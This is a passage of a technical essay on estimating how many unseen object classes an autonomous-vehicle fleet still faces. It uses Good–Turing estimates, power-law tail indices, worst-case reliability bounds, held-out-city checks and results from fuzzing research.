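| City, 30 types | 0.0001 | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| Simple formula | – | 2,996 | 29,957 | 299,573 |

The last row needs no simulation. A type with probability $p$ is absent from $S$ scenarios with a probability of about $e^{-pS}$. Setting this equal to one minus the confidence gives

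$$S \approx \frac{-\ln(1-\text{confidence})}{p}$$

At 95% confidence this is the rule of three. The simulated figures are close to it whenever the hypothetical type is much rarer than all the known ones, although the two motorway figures in the last column are about 11% too high for no obvious reason. In the city set with 30 types, 15 known types have probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005, so the simulated figure also depends on how long those take to appear. In most cases, then, the required amount of data depends almost entirely on a probability that the engineers chose, and Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that choosing it is difficult.

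### Testing the stopping rule

Hauer and colleagues calculate that 46,561 scenarios are enough for 99% confidence in the motorway set with 45 types, if the hypothetical type has a probability of 0.0001. The fictional data set has 50,000 scenarios, so they conclude that the list of types is complete down to that probability.

The list of 45 types came from these same 50,000 scenarios, so they could not have contained a type missing from the list. A real test would require freezing the list and then looking for new types in fresh data, such as a held-out drive.

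Like Roßberg and colleagues' test, the conclusion also covers only one hypothetical type, while a vehicle can meet any of the missing ones. Suppose a road has 45 common types and 100 rare ones, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. After 50,000 scenarios, about 61 of the rare types are still missing, and one scenario in 1,650 belongs to a missing type. An engineer who used the simple formula with $p$ = 0.0001 would already have stopped. The engineer would be right that no missing type has a probability of 0.0001 or more, but the vehicle would keep meeting new types. About 30 of the rare types would have appeared exactly once in the log, which is a clear warning that others are missing. The Good–Turing estimate uses this count, which is not part of the simple formula.

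The full simulation does take singletons into account, but in an impractical way. It treats a type seen once in $R$ scenarios as having a probability of $1/R$, and a 95% chance of drawing that type requires about $3R$ scenarios. The requirement is therefore larger than the data set whenever the data contain a singleton. The invented fleet would need 6.4 million encounters instead of its one million. By then it would probably have found new singletons, which would raise the requirement again, so on a road with many rare classes the fleet might never be allowed to stop collecting.

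### Completeness of what a fleet already knows

Data can also be incomplete because a fleet has recorded too few variations of a familiar event. De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019), in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, measure this for activities such as braking. They describe each braking manoeuvre by its average deceleration, change in speed and final speed, and estimate how often each combination occurs. They measure completeness by the expected squared error of that estimated distribution, which shrinks as data accumulate.

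They applied it to about 2,800 braking manoeuvres from 60 hours of driving by 20 people. With an error threshold of 0.003, about 800 manoeuvres would be enough if deceleration is independent of the two speed variables. Without that assumption, the fleet would need about 28,000. As with Hauer and colleagues' hypothetical type, the engineers' assumption greatly affects their estimate of how much data they need.

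This measure could show that a fleet has recorded enough braking even if it has never encountered a horse. De Gelder and colleagues recognise that missing scenario classes are a different problem, which they describe as an unseen species problem and leave to future work.

A later review, *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025), points out that the 2019 measure has no natural threshold for "enough", because it can take any value from zero upwards. Another method counts distinct sequences of manoeuvres until the count levels off, but nobody knows in advance at what number that will happen. The review also describes a method that fits a curve with a built-in upper limit and reports coverage as a percentage of that limit. This method has the same weakness as the prediction that the fleet will find 32 more classes and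 then no others.

### Choosing when to stop

A fleet operator can avoid these problems by using the novelty rate, instead of the completeness of the class list, to decide when to stop. The operator sets an acceptable rate, then collects data until the upper end of the interval for the estimated rate is below it. The invented fleet's upper end is one novel object every 2,200 miles, so it could stop if the acceptable rate were one every 2,000 miles, but not if it were one every 10,000.

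Staff should also decide in advance the mileages at which they will check. If they recalculate after every drive and stop the first time the result is low enough, they will tend to stop after a stretch that happened to contain few new classes. A held-out drive after the decision would help catch this.

If the purpose is to find new classes for training, the relevant quantity is the number of new classes that the next stretch of driving will add. For the invented fleet, another 10,000 miles should add roughly three, most of them with a single example. The operator can compare the cost of those miles with the cost of getting examples another way, such as staging scenes with unusual objects. Staged scenes can help train the detector, but staff must leave them out of the counts used for the estimate.

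## Predicting how novelty falls as fleet mileage grows

The invented fleet's rate of one novel object every 3,300 miles applies to a log of 100,000 miles. As the vehicles drive further and staff add each new class to the list, novel objects become rarer. How much rarer they will be after one million or ten million miles depends on classes the fleet has mostly not met yet, so a forecast that far ahead needs an assumption about them.

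### Why the rate falls

In this section, $p_s$ is the average number of encounters with class $s$ per mile. If these encounters come at random, the chance that a fleet drives $t$ miles without meeting the class is $e^{-p_st}$. The formula for the expected missing mass then gives an expected novelty rate after $t$ miles of

$$V(t)=\sum_s p_s e^{-p_s t}$$

Every term shrinks as $t$ grows, so the expected rate falls as long as the classes and their frequencies stay fixed. A new kind of scooter going on sale would break this assumption. The table shows how many novel encounters per million miles a single class contributes on average.

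| How often a vehicle meets the class | After 100,000 miles | After 1 million miles | After 10 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10,000 miles | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Every 100,000 miles | 3.7 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Every million miles | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| Every 10 million miles | 0.099 | 0.090 | 0.037 |

As mileage grows, common classes soon stop being novel, but the rarest contribute almost as much novelty as before. After 10 million miles, nearly all the remaining novelty comes from classes that a 100,000-mile log would probably not contain. So the speed of the decline depends on how many rare classes there are.

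The Good–Turing estimate can rise even while the true rate falls. The invented fleet could easily find two new classes in its next 1,000 miles by chance. It would then have about 32 singletons in 101,000 miles, and the estimate would rise from one novel object every 3,300 miles to one every 3,200.

The fleet's own counts can be used to estimate how fast the novelty rate falls over a small increase in mileage. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* shows that the novelty rate, $V(t)$, is the slope of the discovery curve, which plots the number of classes found against miles. The slope of $V(t)$ is $-\sum_s p_s^2e^{-p_st}$, which Good's method estimates as $-2f_2/t^2$. Dividing this by the estimated novelty rate, $f_1/t$, shows that 1% more mileage lowers the rate by about $2f_2/f_1$ percent. For the invented fleet, the drop is 0.93%, with a standard error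 of about 0.3 percentage points.

If that figure stayed at exactly 1%, the rate would be inversely proportional to mileage. This happens when each tenfold band of encounter frequency holds the same number of classes, for example when there are as many between one encounter per 100,000 miles and one per million as between one per million and one per 10 million. The rate falls faster if each rarer band holds fewer classes than the last, and more slowly if each holds more.

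### When the number of classes is limited

A limit on the number of classes gives a limit on the novelty rate, whatever the frequencies are. The contribution of one class, $pe^{-pt}$, is largest when $p=1/t$, where it equals $1/(et)$. With $N$ classes, therefore,

$$V(t)\le \frac{N}{et}$$

Bishop and Bloomfield found this bound for software faults in 1996. They restated and extended it in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (2002). They assume that fault frequencies stay fixed and that engineers correct each fault as soon as it causes a failure. Here, a fault corresponds to a missing class, a failure to an encounter with that class, and a correction to adding the class to the list. Berend and Kontorovich prove the same bound for the missing mass, with $t$ counted in encounters instead of miles.

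The bound is close to the best possible. Berend and Kontorovich describe a road on which every class but one has a frequency of about $1/t$, and the expected missing mass there is at least about 80% of the bound. But this road is different for each $t$. On any one road with a finite number of classes, the rate eventually falls exponentially, once the fleet has driven far enough to meet even the rarest class several times.

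The fleet can apply the bound to the classes still missing from its log and count only the new miles. If 32 classes are missing, the expected rate of novel objects after another million miles will be at most 12 per million miles, or one every 85,000 miles. The actual rate can be somewhat higher because the bound limits an average. In the worst case, each of the 32 classes turns up about once per million miles. About 12 of them would still be missing after the additional million miles, though the number could easily be 17.

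However, 32 is only a lower bound on the number of missing classes. If 1,000 were missing, the same calculation would allow up to 368 novel encounters per million miles after another million miles of driving, more than the present rate of 300. That maximum falls below the present rate only if fewer than about 800 classes are missing. Engineers can't get an upper limit on the number of missing classes from the log, so they would need a separate argument for one.

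Bishop and Bloomfield also work out the chance of operating for a further period without a failure. Suppose the operator wants a vehicle to have at least a 90% chance of driving 10,000 miles without meeting a novel object. For short periods, their formula says that the fleet first needs at most

$$\frac{N\times 10{,}000}{e\times 0.1}$$

miles of new data. With 32 missing classes this is about 1.2 million miles, however common or rare the classes are. With 320 it is 12 million.

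This bound assumes that staff notice every new class the first time a vehicle meets it. If they need $d$ encounters on average, the bound becomes $Nd/(et)$. In an earlier example, an upload trigger and human reviewers together caught 45% of unusual objects. At that rate, $d$ would be about 2.2, so the fleet would need 2.2 times as many miles for the same bound.

### A lower limit when frequencies vary widely

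The worst case requires all the missing classes to be about equally common, which is unlikely on a real road. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, get a lower limit by assuming that the logarithms of the frequencies follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$V(t)\le\frac{N}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma t}$$

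The formula follows from the height of the bell curve. A wider curve is lower, so fewer classes lie near any one frequency, including $1/t$, the frequency that matters most. At the peak there are $N/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)$ classes per unit of the natural logarithm of frequency. If the density were that high everywhere, the rate would equal the density divided by $t$. The real rate must be lower because the density falls away from the peak.

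This limit is lower than $N/(et)$ when $\sigma$ is above 1.084. Bishop and Bloomfield list values of $\sigma$ between 2.56 and 3.51 for seven IBM and Stratus software products. With $\sigma$ = 3, about two thirds of faults have a frequency within a factor of 20 of the median frequency, and the limit is 2.8 times lower than $N/(et)$.

They expect a bell curve because a program reaches a given line of code only after a series of branches. The frequency of a fault on that line is therefore a product of many branch probabilities, and the logarithm of such a product tends towards a bell curve. They checked this on a program of about 10,000 lines written for the European Space Agency. Its execution rates fitted the curve well, though less so at the extremes.

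Something similar may hold for objects on roads. The frequency of ladders in the road depends on how many people own one, how often they carry it on a vehicle, how often it falls off and how long it lies there. This is only an analogy, since nobody appears to have measured $\sigma$ for road objects. If the invented fleet's roads had 272 classes and $\sigma$ were 3, the limit after the original 100,000 miles would be one novel object every 2,800 miles, compared with the Good–Turing estimate of one every 3,300 miles and the general bound of one every 1,000.

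### When rarer classes keep turning up

No such limit exists if the number of classes is unbounded. Berend and Kontorovich prove that for any rate of decline towards zero, however slow, there is a distribution with infinitely many classes whose missing mass declines more slowly. They also show that if no more than $\ell$ classes have frequencies within a factor of two of each other, the missing mass is at most a constant times $\ell/t$, even with infinitely many classes.

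A power law is a common model for roads with many rare classes. The number of classes with a frequency above $x$ is then roughly proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$ when $x$ is small. The exponent $\alpha$, called the tail index, is between 0 and 1, and a higher value means more very rare classes. At $\alpha$ = 0.5, about 3.2 times as many classes have frequencies between one encounter per 10 million miles and one per million as between one per million and one per 100,000. At $\alpha$ = 0.125, the ratio is only 1.3.

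On such a road, the number of classes found grows in proportion to $t^\alpha$. The novelty rate is the slope of that curve, so it falls in proportion to

$$t^{\alpha-1}$$

The table starts from the invented fleet's present rate and shows how far a vehicle would drive between novel objects once the fleet has driven 10 and 100 times its original mileage. With $\alpha$ = 0, the classes are spread evenly over the frequency scale and the rate is inversely proportional to mileage.

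| Assumption about the missing classes | After 1 million miles in total | After 10 million miles in total |
|---|---|---|
| 32 classes, all equally common | One every 15 million miles | Practically never |
| Tail index 0 | One every 33,000 miles | One every 330,000 miles |
| Tail index 0.125 | One every 25,000 miles | One every 190,000 miles |
| Tail index 0.5 | One every 11,000 miles | One every 33,000 miles |
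| Tail index 0.8 | One every 5,300 miles | One every 8,400 miles |

When a fleet's mileage grows 100-fold, the novelty rate falls about 56-fold at $\alpha$ = 0.125, but only 10-fold at 0.5 and 2.5-fold at 0.8. Cutting the rate to a tenth requires 14 times the mileage at $\alpha$ = 0.125, 100 times at 0.5 and 100,000 times at 0.8.

### Estimating the tail index

The simplest estimate of the tail index is the number of classes met exactly once divided by the number of classes found. For the invented fleet, it is 30/240, or 0.125. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* extends this estimate to any count r, as r times the number of classes met exactly r times, divided by the number met at least r times. The fleet's counts give 0.133 for r = 2 and 0.138 for r = 3. The three estimates are close, so the counts look much like a power law with a tail index just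 above 0.1.

If one power law covered every class from cars to emus, the estimate of 0.125 would have a standard error of about 0.02, and the forecast would be fairly precise. Within two standard errors, the rate would fall by a factor of 46 to 68 as mileage grew 100-fold.

But the estimate depends heavily on common classes, which have little to do with how many rare ones exist. The classes the fleet has met only once or twice are more relevant. If class frequencies follow a power law with tail index $\alpha$, 1% more mileage lowers the rate of meeting new classes by $1-\alpha$ percent. The figure of 0.93% therefore gives a tail index of about 0.07, but with a standard error of 0.3, even 0.5 would not be surprising.

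The ratio of singletons to classes also overestimates the tail index when the true index is zero. Fisher's series, which fitted the moths from Rothamsted, has a tail index of zero, but the ratio approaches zero so slowly that a million draws with about 240 classes would still give about 0.1. The moths give 35/240, or 0.146. The fleet's 0.125 could therefore come from a road whose tail index is zero. In Good's sample of newspaper English, 2,976 of the 6,001 different words occurred once, a ratio of about 0.5.

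More data improves the estimate slowly. Favaro and Naulet (2021), in *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations*, study a more refined estimate that uses all the counts. They prove that for suitably regular power laws its error shrinks roughly as $n^{-\alpha/2}\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of encounters. At $\alpha$ = 0.125, halving the error would take at least 65,000 times as much data, because each class provides one piece of evidence about the tail and new classes appear slowly when $\alpha$ is small.

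Favaro and Naulet tested the estimate 1,000 times in each of several settings, on artificial data that followed a power law exactly. The table gives the typical error, which is the square root of the mean squared error they report.

| True tail index | 1,000 observations | 1 million observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.052 | 0.021 |
| 0.5 | 0.036 | 0.005 |
| 0.8 | 0.014 | 0.001 |

These errors are small enough for most purposes, but they apply only to data that follow a power law. If the tail index $\alpha$ is known, $\lambda$ times as much further driving should add $(1+\lambda)^\alpha-1$ times the number of classes found so far. For the invented fleet, with $\alpha$ = 0.125, another 100,000 miles should add about 22 classes, within the range of 16 to 25 from the Good–Toulmin series. Another million miles should add about 84, compared with 32 in the earlier prediction from Chao's lower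 bound.

On simulated power-law data with $\alpha$ = 0.8, the forecasts stayed fairly accurate even for 10,000 times the original sample. The method also did well on books, Wikipedia pages, emails and tweets, which all roughly follow power laws. Favaro and Naulet warn that data can refute a power law but never fully confirm one. They recommend looking at how the data arise for reasons to expect a power law.

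Favaro and Naulet (2023) show in *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* that data alone cannot determine the tail index. They prove that for any distribution and any tail index between 0 and 1, there is another distribution with that tail index that is almost indistinguishable from the first. One can build it by giving the new tail such a small share of the total probability that a log would almost never contain any of its classes. A tail index estimated from a log therefore describes the classes that the log is long enough to reach, and the pattern may change among rarer ones.

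### One vehicle and a whole fleet

A fleet's novelty rate per mile can fall while the number of novel objects it meets in a year rises. Suppose one fleet has ten times the recorded mileage of another and drives ten times as far each year. At $\alpha$ = 0.5, the larger fleet's rate per mile is 3.2 times lower, so it meets about 3.2 times as many novel objects in a year. At $\alpha$ = 0.125 it meets 1.3 times as many, and at $\alpha$ = 0 it meets the same number. If only a few classes are missing from its data, the larger fleet may meet almost no novel objects.

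With the invented fleet's figures, a fleet that has logged 100,000 miles and then drives another 100,000 in a year should meet about 30 novel objects, counted against a frozen class list. A fleet that has logged a million miles and then drives another million in a year should meet about 95 if $\alpha$ is 0.5, or about 40 if $\alpha$ is 0.125. The larger fleet's operator receives more reports, but each of its vehicles meets something new less often than the smaller fleet's vehicles do.

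Each total equals the number of singletons expected in that fleet's log, because the novelty rate is $f_1/t$ and the fleet drives another $t$ miles. So if the number of singletons is rising, the yearly total for a fleet growing this way will rise too.

The total grows much faster if an operator adds vehicles without adding to the data. A thousand vehicles that each drive 10,000 miles a year would cover 10 million miles. If they all relied on the original 100,000-mile log, they would have about 3,000 encounters a year with classes absent from it.

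### Koopman's two cases

Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of automated vehicles, used an example in his NASA workshop talk *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) to argue that testing may stop helping. He described two vehicles that each meet an unsafe "surprise", such as extreme weather, strange behaviour or an unusual object, once per million miles. The first vehicle faces 100 types of surprise, each turning up once per 100 million miles. The second faces 100,000 types, each turning up once per 100 billion miles.

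Both vehicles then drive a billion miles, and engineers fix every type of surprise that appears.

| | 100 types | 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of times each type appears | 10 | 0.01 |
| Types still unseen, on average | 0.005 | 99,000 |
| Average distance between new surprises | 22 billion miles | 1.01 million miles |
| Types seen exactly once, on average | 0.05 | 990 |

Testing solves the first vehicle's problem but barely affects the second's, whose rate would take 69 billion miles to halve. The bound $N/(et)$ is correct for the second vehicle but isn't useful until 37 billion miles, when it first drops below the starting rate. After a billion miles, it still allows one surprise every 27,000 miles.

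Koopman calls this limit on what testing can achieve the "heavy tail testing ceiling". In a blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he argues that repeatedly driving, failing and fixing may never make a vehicle acceptably safe if surprises have a heavy tail. He concludes that vehicles must be able to detect when they meet something new.

The arithmetic is right, but neither case is a power law. Both have a finite number of equally common types, and the second has a great many of them. If type frequencies followed a power law, the rate would keep falling, though perhaps too slowly to matter much in practice. At $\alpha$ = 0.8, the rate after a billion test miles would be 2.5 times lower than after 10 million. Koopman puts a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on one slide, and the talk has no data on which case is closer to real roads.

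### How much data would tell the cases apart

About 24 million miles of driving, less than 3% of the billion, would be enough to tell which of Koopman's two vehicles one has. A vehicle would meet about 24 surprises in that distance. With 100 types, the chance that all 24 are of different types is just under 5%, whereas with 100,000 types they would almost certainly all be different.

After the billion miles, the Good–Turing estimate for the second vehicle would be about 990 singletons in a billion miles, almost exactly the true rate. An engineer who counted singletons could therefore tell the second vehicle from the first.

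A mixture of common and very rare classes is much harder to recognise. Suppose that two thirds of the invented fleet's novelty rate comes from classes spread evenly over the frequency scale, and the remaining third comes from an enormous number of classes that each turn up once in 10 billion miles. Together, these very rare classes supply one novel object every 10,000 miles, and this part of the rate will not fall at any realistic mileage. On another road, the whole novelty rate comes from evenly spread classes and falls in inverse proportion to mileage.

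| Miles driven | Singletons if all the missing classes are evenly spread | Singletons with the very rare classes |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 | 30 |
| 200,000 | 30 | 40 |
| 400,000 | 30 | 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 30 | 120 |

After 100,000 miles, both roads produce 30 singletons on average. The road with very rare classes should have slightly fewer classes met two or three times, but the difference is smaller than chance variation. The roads are still hard to distinguish at 200,000 miles, since each count of singletons varies by about five or six, but the difference is clear at 400,000 miles.

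If the very rare classes supplied only one novel object every 100,000 miles, the fleet would have to drive about ten times as far, or several million miles, to detect them. It has to drive until such classes have produced tens of singletons. Ruling out a permanent rate of one novel object every 10,000 miles therefore takes far less driving than ruling out a rate of one every million miles.

A measured decline from one novel object every 1,000 miles to one every 3,300 does not show that the rate will continue to fall to one every 100,000. Forecasts for two or three times the present mileage rest mostly on data, but a forecast for 100 times the mileage depends mostly on what is assumed about rarer classes. An operator that needs such a long-range forecast could calculate it for several tail indices, such as 0, 0.125 and 0.5, and update it each time the mileage doubles.

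### Discovery curves from real driving

Nobody appears to have published a discovery curve from a real fleet, which would show how quickly new object classes stop appearing over the mileage it covers. Researchers have studied how complete their collections of driving scenarios are, but their methods mostly start from a fixed list of categories, which forces the curve to level off.

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024), for example, uses highD, the motorway recordings that Roßberg and colleagues also used. It searches more than 40,000 km of driving for scenarios in ten categories, such as following another vehicle at a steady speed. A curve of the number of categories found could not rise above ten.

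*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) builds its classes from combinations of features. In one example, a vehicle turns left at a junction, and three features may each be present or absent, which gives eight possible classes. A recording of one class therefore covers an eighth of the total. New combinations can keep turning up for a long time, but their number is finite and known in advance.

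That makes it a good fit for the bound $N/(et)$, with $t$ now counting independent recordings. With eight classes, about 300 recordings are enough to bring the expected missing mass below 1%. With 20 such features there would be about a million classes, and the same guarantee would need 39 million recordings. (The real requirement would probably be much lower, because many combinations never occur.)

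Like de Gelder and colleagues' study of braking, *How Much Data is Enough?* (2017) examines how much data is needed to describe something already known. It draws on a project in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in which 2,842 vehicles had logged 34.9 million miles by April 2016. That is about 350 times the invented fleet's distance, but the study extracts only one familiar behaviour, following the car in front.

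Recorded manoeuvres suit a discovery curve better. *Classification of Driving Maneuvers in Urban Traffic for Parametrization of Test Scenarios* (Hartjen, Philipp and colleagues) describes how to detect manoeuvres in recordings of urban test drives. Researchers can then count the different sequences of manoeuvres as the recordings grow. If that count levels off, the recordings probably contain most of the common sequences that the chosen manoeuvres can describe. The count of object classes might still keep rising, because people can leave almost anything on a road, while a driver can steer and brake in only a limited number of ways.

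The driving evidence therefore does not show whether object classes fit the finite case or the power law. The nearest examples with open lists come from other fields, and their tail indices range from near zero for moths to about 0.5 for English words.

A fleet operator with an open class list can draw its own curve with almost no extra work by taking random quarters and halves of the log and counting the singletons in each. If the full log has 30 singletons, a random quarter should have about 30 if $\alpha$ = 0, 25 if $\alpha$ = 0.125 and 15 if $\alpha$ = 0.5. With so few singletons, the operator could probably tell an $\alpha$ of 0.5 from 0, but not 0.125 from 0.

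## Checking whether past driving represents future driving

The Good–Turing estimate, and every forecast built on it, assumes that future encounters come from the same distribution as past ones, with each class keeping the probability it had while the fleet was recording. Comparing random quarters of a log can't test this assumption. Every quarter contains the same mix of cities and months, so the quarters will give similar results even if the next city has many objects the fleet has never met. Esty's interval of 15 to 45 in a million accounts for chance in which objects the invented fleet met, but not for a move to another country.

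Past driving does not represent future driving if the vehicles drive in new places or seasons, if engineers went looking for odd objects when they collected the data, or if people start using objects that did not exist before.

### Leaving out one city or month

Suppose the invented fleet drove 20,000 miles in each of five cities. Its staff can treat one of them as if it were new.

1. They set that city's recordings aside and list the classes met in the other four.
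2. They calculate the Good–Turing estimate from those four cities alone.
3. They count the encounters in the fifth city with classes not on the list, and compare the count with the estimate.
4. They repeat this with each of the other cities left out.

If the cities are alike, the four remaining ones should have about 29 singletons in 80,000 miles. That predicts one novel object every 2,700 miles, or about seven in the city left out. Suppose instead that only one city has horse-drawn carriages, and that the fleet met 60 of them there. Leaving out that city gives about 67 novel encounters there, or one every 300 miles. The estimate from the full log doesn't reflect this difference, because a class met 60 times adds nothing to $f_1$.

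Staff should count the new classes as well as the encounters, since 60 carriages are evidence of only one local class. A class met once doesn't help with the comparison, because it appears in only one city however similar the cities are. Differences between cities show up in classes that the fleet met several times but only in one city.

The check also gives five measurements of how often a vehicle meets new object classes in an unfamiliar city. If the operator picks the next city the same way it picked those five, there is at most a one in six chance that the next city's rate will be higher than all five. This guarantee is weak, and it is weaker still if the operator started with the easiest cities.

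Leaving out a month works the same way, but it can overstate how often a vehicle driving all year will meet new object classes. A log that covers a whole year already contains December's Christmas trees, but leaving out December counts them as new. The check is more useful for a fleet that has recorded only nine months, because it suggests how often new classes might appear in the other three. With several years of data, staff can leave out the latest year, which is the closest match to the future driving they are trying to predict.

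New classes are usually too rare to compare month by month, but staff can compare uncommon known classes, such as ladders, instead. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, suggests the turning point test for checking whether results are independent draws from one distribution. To apply it, staff would record how many ladders were seen each month, then count the months with a total higher than both neighbouring months or lower than both. If the totals are independent draws from one distribution, twelve months should include about seven such months. Three or fewer would suggest a trend or a seasonal pattern.

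### What driving datasets show about place

Nobody appears to have published a driving study that leaves out a city or month of data and counts the object classes found only there. Studies that compare places usually remove such classes first. For example, *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) sorts images from four datasets by recording city. The datasets have 19 to 38 classes each, but the comparison uses only the 19 that all four share, so no city can contain a new one.

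Comparing the class lists does not help much either. According to *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), the Indian Driving Dataset has 26 classes and the European dataset Cityscapes has 19. Some of the additional classes are new, but others subdivide Cityscapes classes, so the difference of seven reflects both a change of country and a change in how classes are defined.

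There is good evidence that location affects how well detectors recognise familiar classes. Sun and colleagues trained a vehicle detector on laser scans from San Francisco and found that, in suburban areas of Phoenix and Mountain View, it scored 8.0 points lower than a detector trained in those suburbs. When they tested the suburban detector in San Francisco, it scored 7.6 points lower than the one trained there. If a move within the United States changes the appearance of ordinary traffic that much, it would be unwise to assume rare objects stay the same.

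### When the mix of known conditions changes

If the log covers all the conditions a vehicle will meet but in the wrong proportions, staff can calculate a separate rate for each condition and weight it by that condition's share of the planned driving. Suppose 10 of the fleet's 30 singletons came from 10,000 miles of night driving and 20 from 90,000 miles of day driving. The novelty rate is one object every 1,000 miles at night and one every 4,500 by day. If half of the future driving is at night, the combined rate is one every 1,600 miles, about twice the original estimate.

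Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, give an upper limit for the same situation. They wrote for nuclear protection systems, which must shut down a reactor in several kinds of incident. Suppose the system has passed $n_i$ tests of incident type $i$ without a failure, and that this type will make up a share $p_i$ of incidents in operation. With confidence $C$, the probability of failure in the next incident is at most

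$$\max_i\left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right)\ln\frac{1}{1-C}$$

At 95% confidence the logarithm is 3, so this is the rule of three applied to the type with the fewest tests relative to its future share. In the paper's example, a system passes 3,000 tests, of which only six (0.2%) are of the rarest type. The limit is 1 in 1,000 if each type is as common in operation as in testing. If the rarest type instead makes up 10.2% of operation, the limit becomes 51 in 1,000, or 40 with an exact calculation. Another 300 tests of that type would lower it to about 2 in 1,000.

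For a fleet, the types of incident are driving conditions, the tests are miles of a held-out drive, and a failure is an encounter with a class not on the frozen list. Suppose a fleet drives 10,000 such miles, 100 of them in snow, and meets nothing new. The usual limit on the rate is one novel object every 3,300 miles. If snow will make up 20% of future driving, the limit rises to one every 170 miles. Another 1,900 miles in snow without a novel object would bring it back to one every 3,300.

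The method requires that the fleet meet no novel object at all. The invented fleet has only a 5% chance of that in 10,000 miles, or about 50% if classes are grouped by how the vehicle should respond. The miles must also be independent, the conditions must not overlap, and the operator must state the future mix of conditions in advance. Finally, the objects found within each condition must not change between past and future driving. Snowy roads in one city may have different objects from snowy roads in another, and changing the weights does not correct for that.

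Having no data for a condition is even worse. If 2% of future encounters will be in snow and the fleet has never recorded any snow, the limit has to allow for all of those encounters being novel, which alone contributes 20,000 per million encounters.

The worst-case bound on the novelty rate, $N/(et)$, also depends on future driving resembling past driving. Bishop points out in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* that the bound cannot predict a program's reliability after a major change in how people use it. In one example, 99% of test runs go down one branch of a program and 1% go down the other. When later use is split evenly between the branches, the bound rises 17-fold. Bishop's correction for such changes assumes that every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault, an assumption with no obvious equivalent for roads.

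### When engineers look for odd objects

Engineers who want training data may search for more examples of a class the fleet has just found. This lowers the Good–Turing estimate even though the classes still missing are as common as before. If the engineers find a second example for 20 of the invented fleet's 30 singletons, $f_1$ falls to 10 and the estimate falls to one novel object every 10,000 miles. Sending vehicles to farm shows would raise the estimate, because it would add singletons rarely seen on ordinary roads.

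Software testers have studied a similar problem. A fuzzer is a tool that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to a program to find bugs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal and the path it takes through the program's code as its species. The Good–Turing method then estimates the chance that the next input will take a new path.

If a fuzzer has a fixed preference for one kind of input, the estimates are still valid for that fuzzer. Similarly, a fleet that always drives twice as much near building sites gets a valid estimate for that mix of roads. But many modern fuzzers change their preferences during the test. They keep each input that reached new code and generate variations of it, which changes the probabilities of the paths. Böhme calls this adaptive bias.

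Böhme ran such a fuzzer on six programs, ten times each for 100 hours, and used Chao's formula to estimate the total number of paths. The third column is the total implied by the average estimates after six hours.

| Program | Paths found after 6 hours | Estimated total at that point | Paths found after 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| json | 2,612 | 2,650 | 2,665 |
| wireshark | 427 | 440 | 456 |
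| libjpeg-turbo | 2,224 | 2,340 | 2,623 |
| openssl | 1,041 | 1,210 | 1,444 |
| libxml2 | 5,071 | 8,850 | 7,656 |
| ffmpeg | 2,420 | 3,370 | 2,568 |

Four of the estimates had already proved too low by the 100-hour mark. Böhme ran the libxml2 test for 800 hours and found 10,846 paths, which showed that its estimate was also too low. Chao's formula gives a lower bound, so low estimates would be expected even without adaptive bias. The ffmpeg estimate looks far too high.

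The discovery curves could also level off and then jump. In one libjpeg-turbo run, the number of paths found rose suddenly from about 2,000 to 2,500 at around 65 hours. This can happen when a fuzzer first produces a "magic number", a value that identifies a file type. Without it, the program never runs most of its code. Böhme compares fuzzing without this value to surveying the world's rainforests without visiting Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else. A fleet's first visit to a port or a ski resort could cause a similar jump in the number of object classes it has met.

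Böhme was fairly optimistic because the bias shrank as discoveries slowed. After 18 hours, forecasts for up to four hours ahead were within 2% of the actual number of paths. This measure is lenient because most of those paths were already known when Böhme made the forecasts.

Later results were worse. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the ordinary estimators substantially understate the remaining risk when a fuzzer adapts. A tester who relies on them to decide when to stop might need to run the test orders of magnitude longer. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) examined week-long tests of 32 programs. For 31 of them, discoveries plotted against the logarithm of time showed no sign of a plateau. Where the true total was unknown, the fuzzers eventually exceeded every total that the estimators predicted.

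### How well the corrections work

In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues correct for adaptive bias by working with short stretches of a test, during which the way the fuzzer chooses inputs changes little. They shuffle the data in each stretch, calculate the ordinary estimate from the shuffled data, and fit a straight line to the logarithms of the estimates and of the testing time. A straight line here means the discovery rate follows a power law. For four of five programs, the error was at least ten times smaller than with a standard method from ecology.

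Estimating the present rate is still difficult. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) tested estimates of the chance that a fuzzer's next input reaches new code. When the fuzzer did not adapt, their own estimator had an average error of less than twice the true value for seven of eight programs. When it did adapt, one existing correction gave results about 2,600 times too low on average, and at least 100 times too low for every program. Another was about 70 times too high, and Lee and Böhme's improved version of it was still about 33 times too high.

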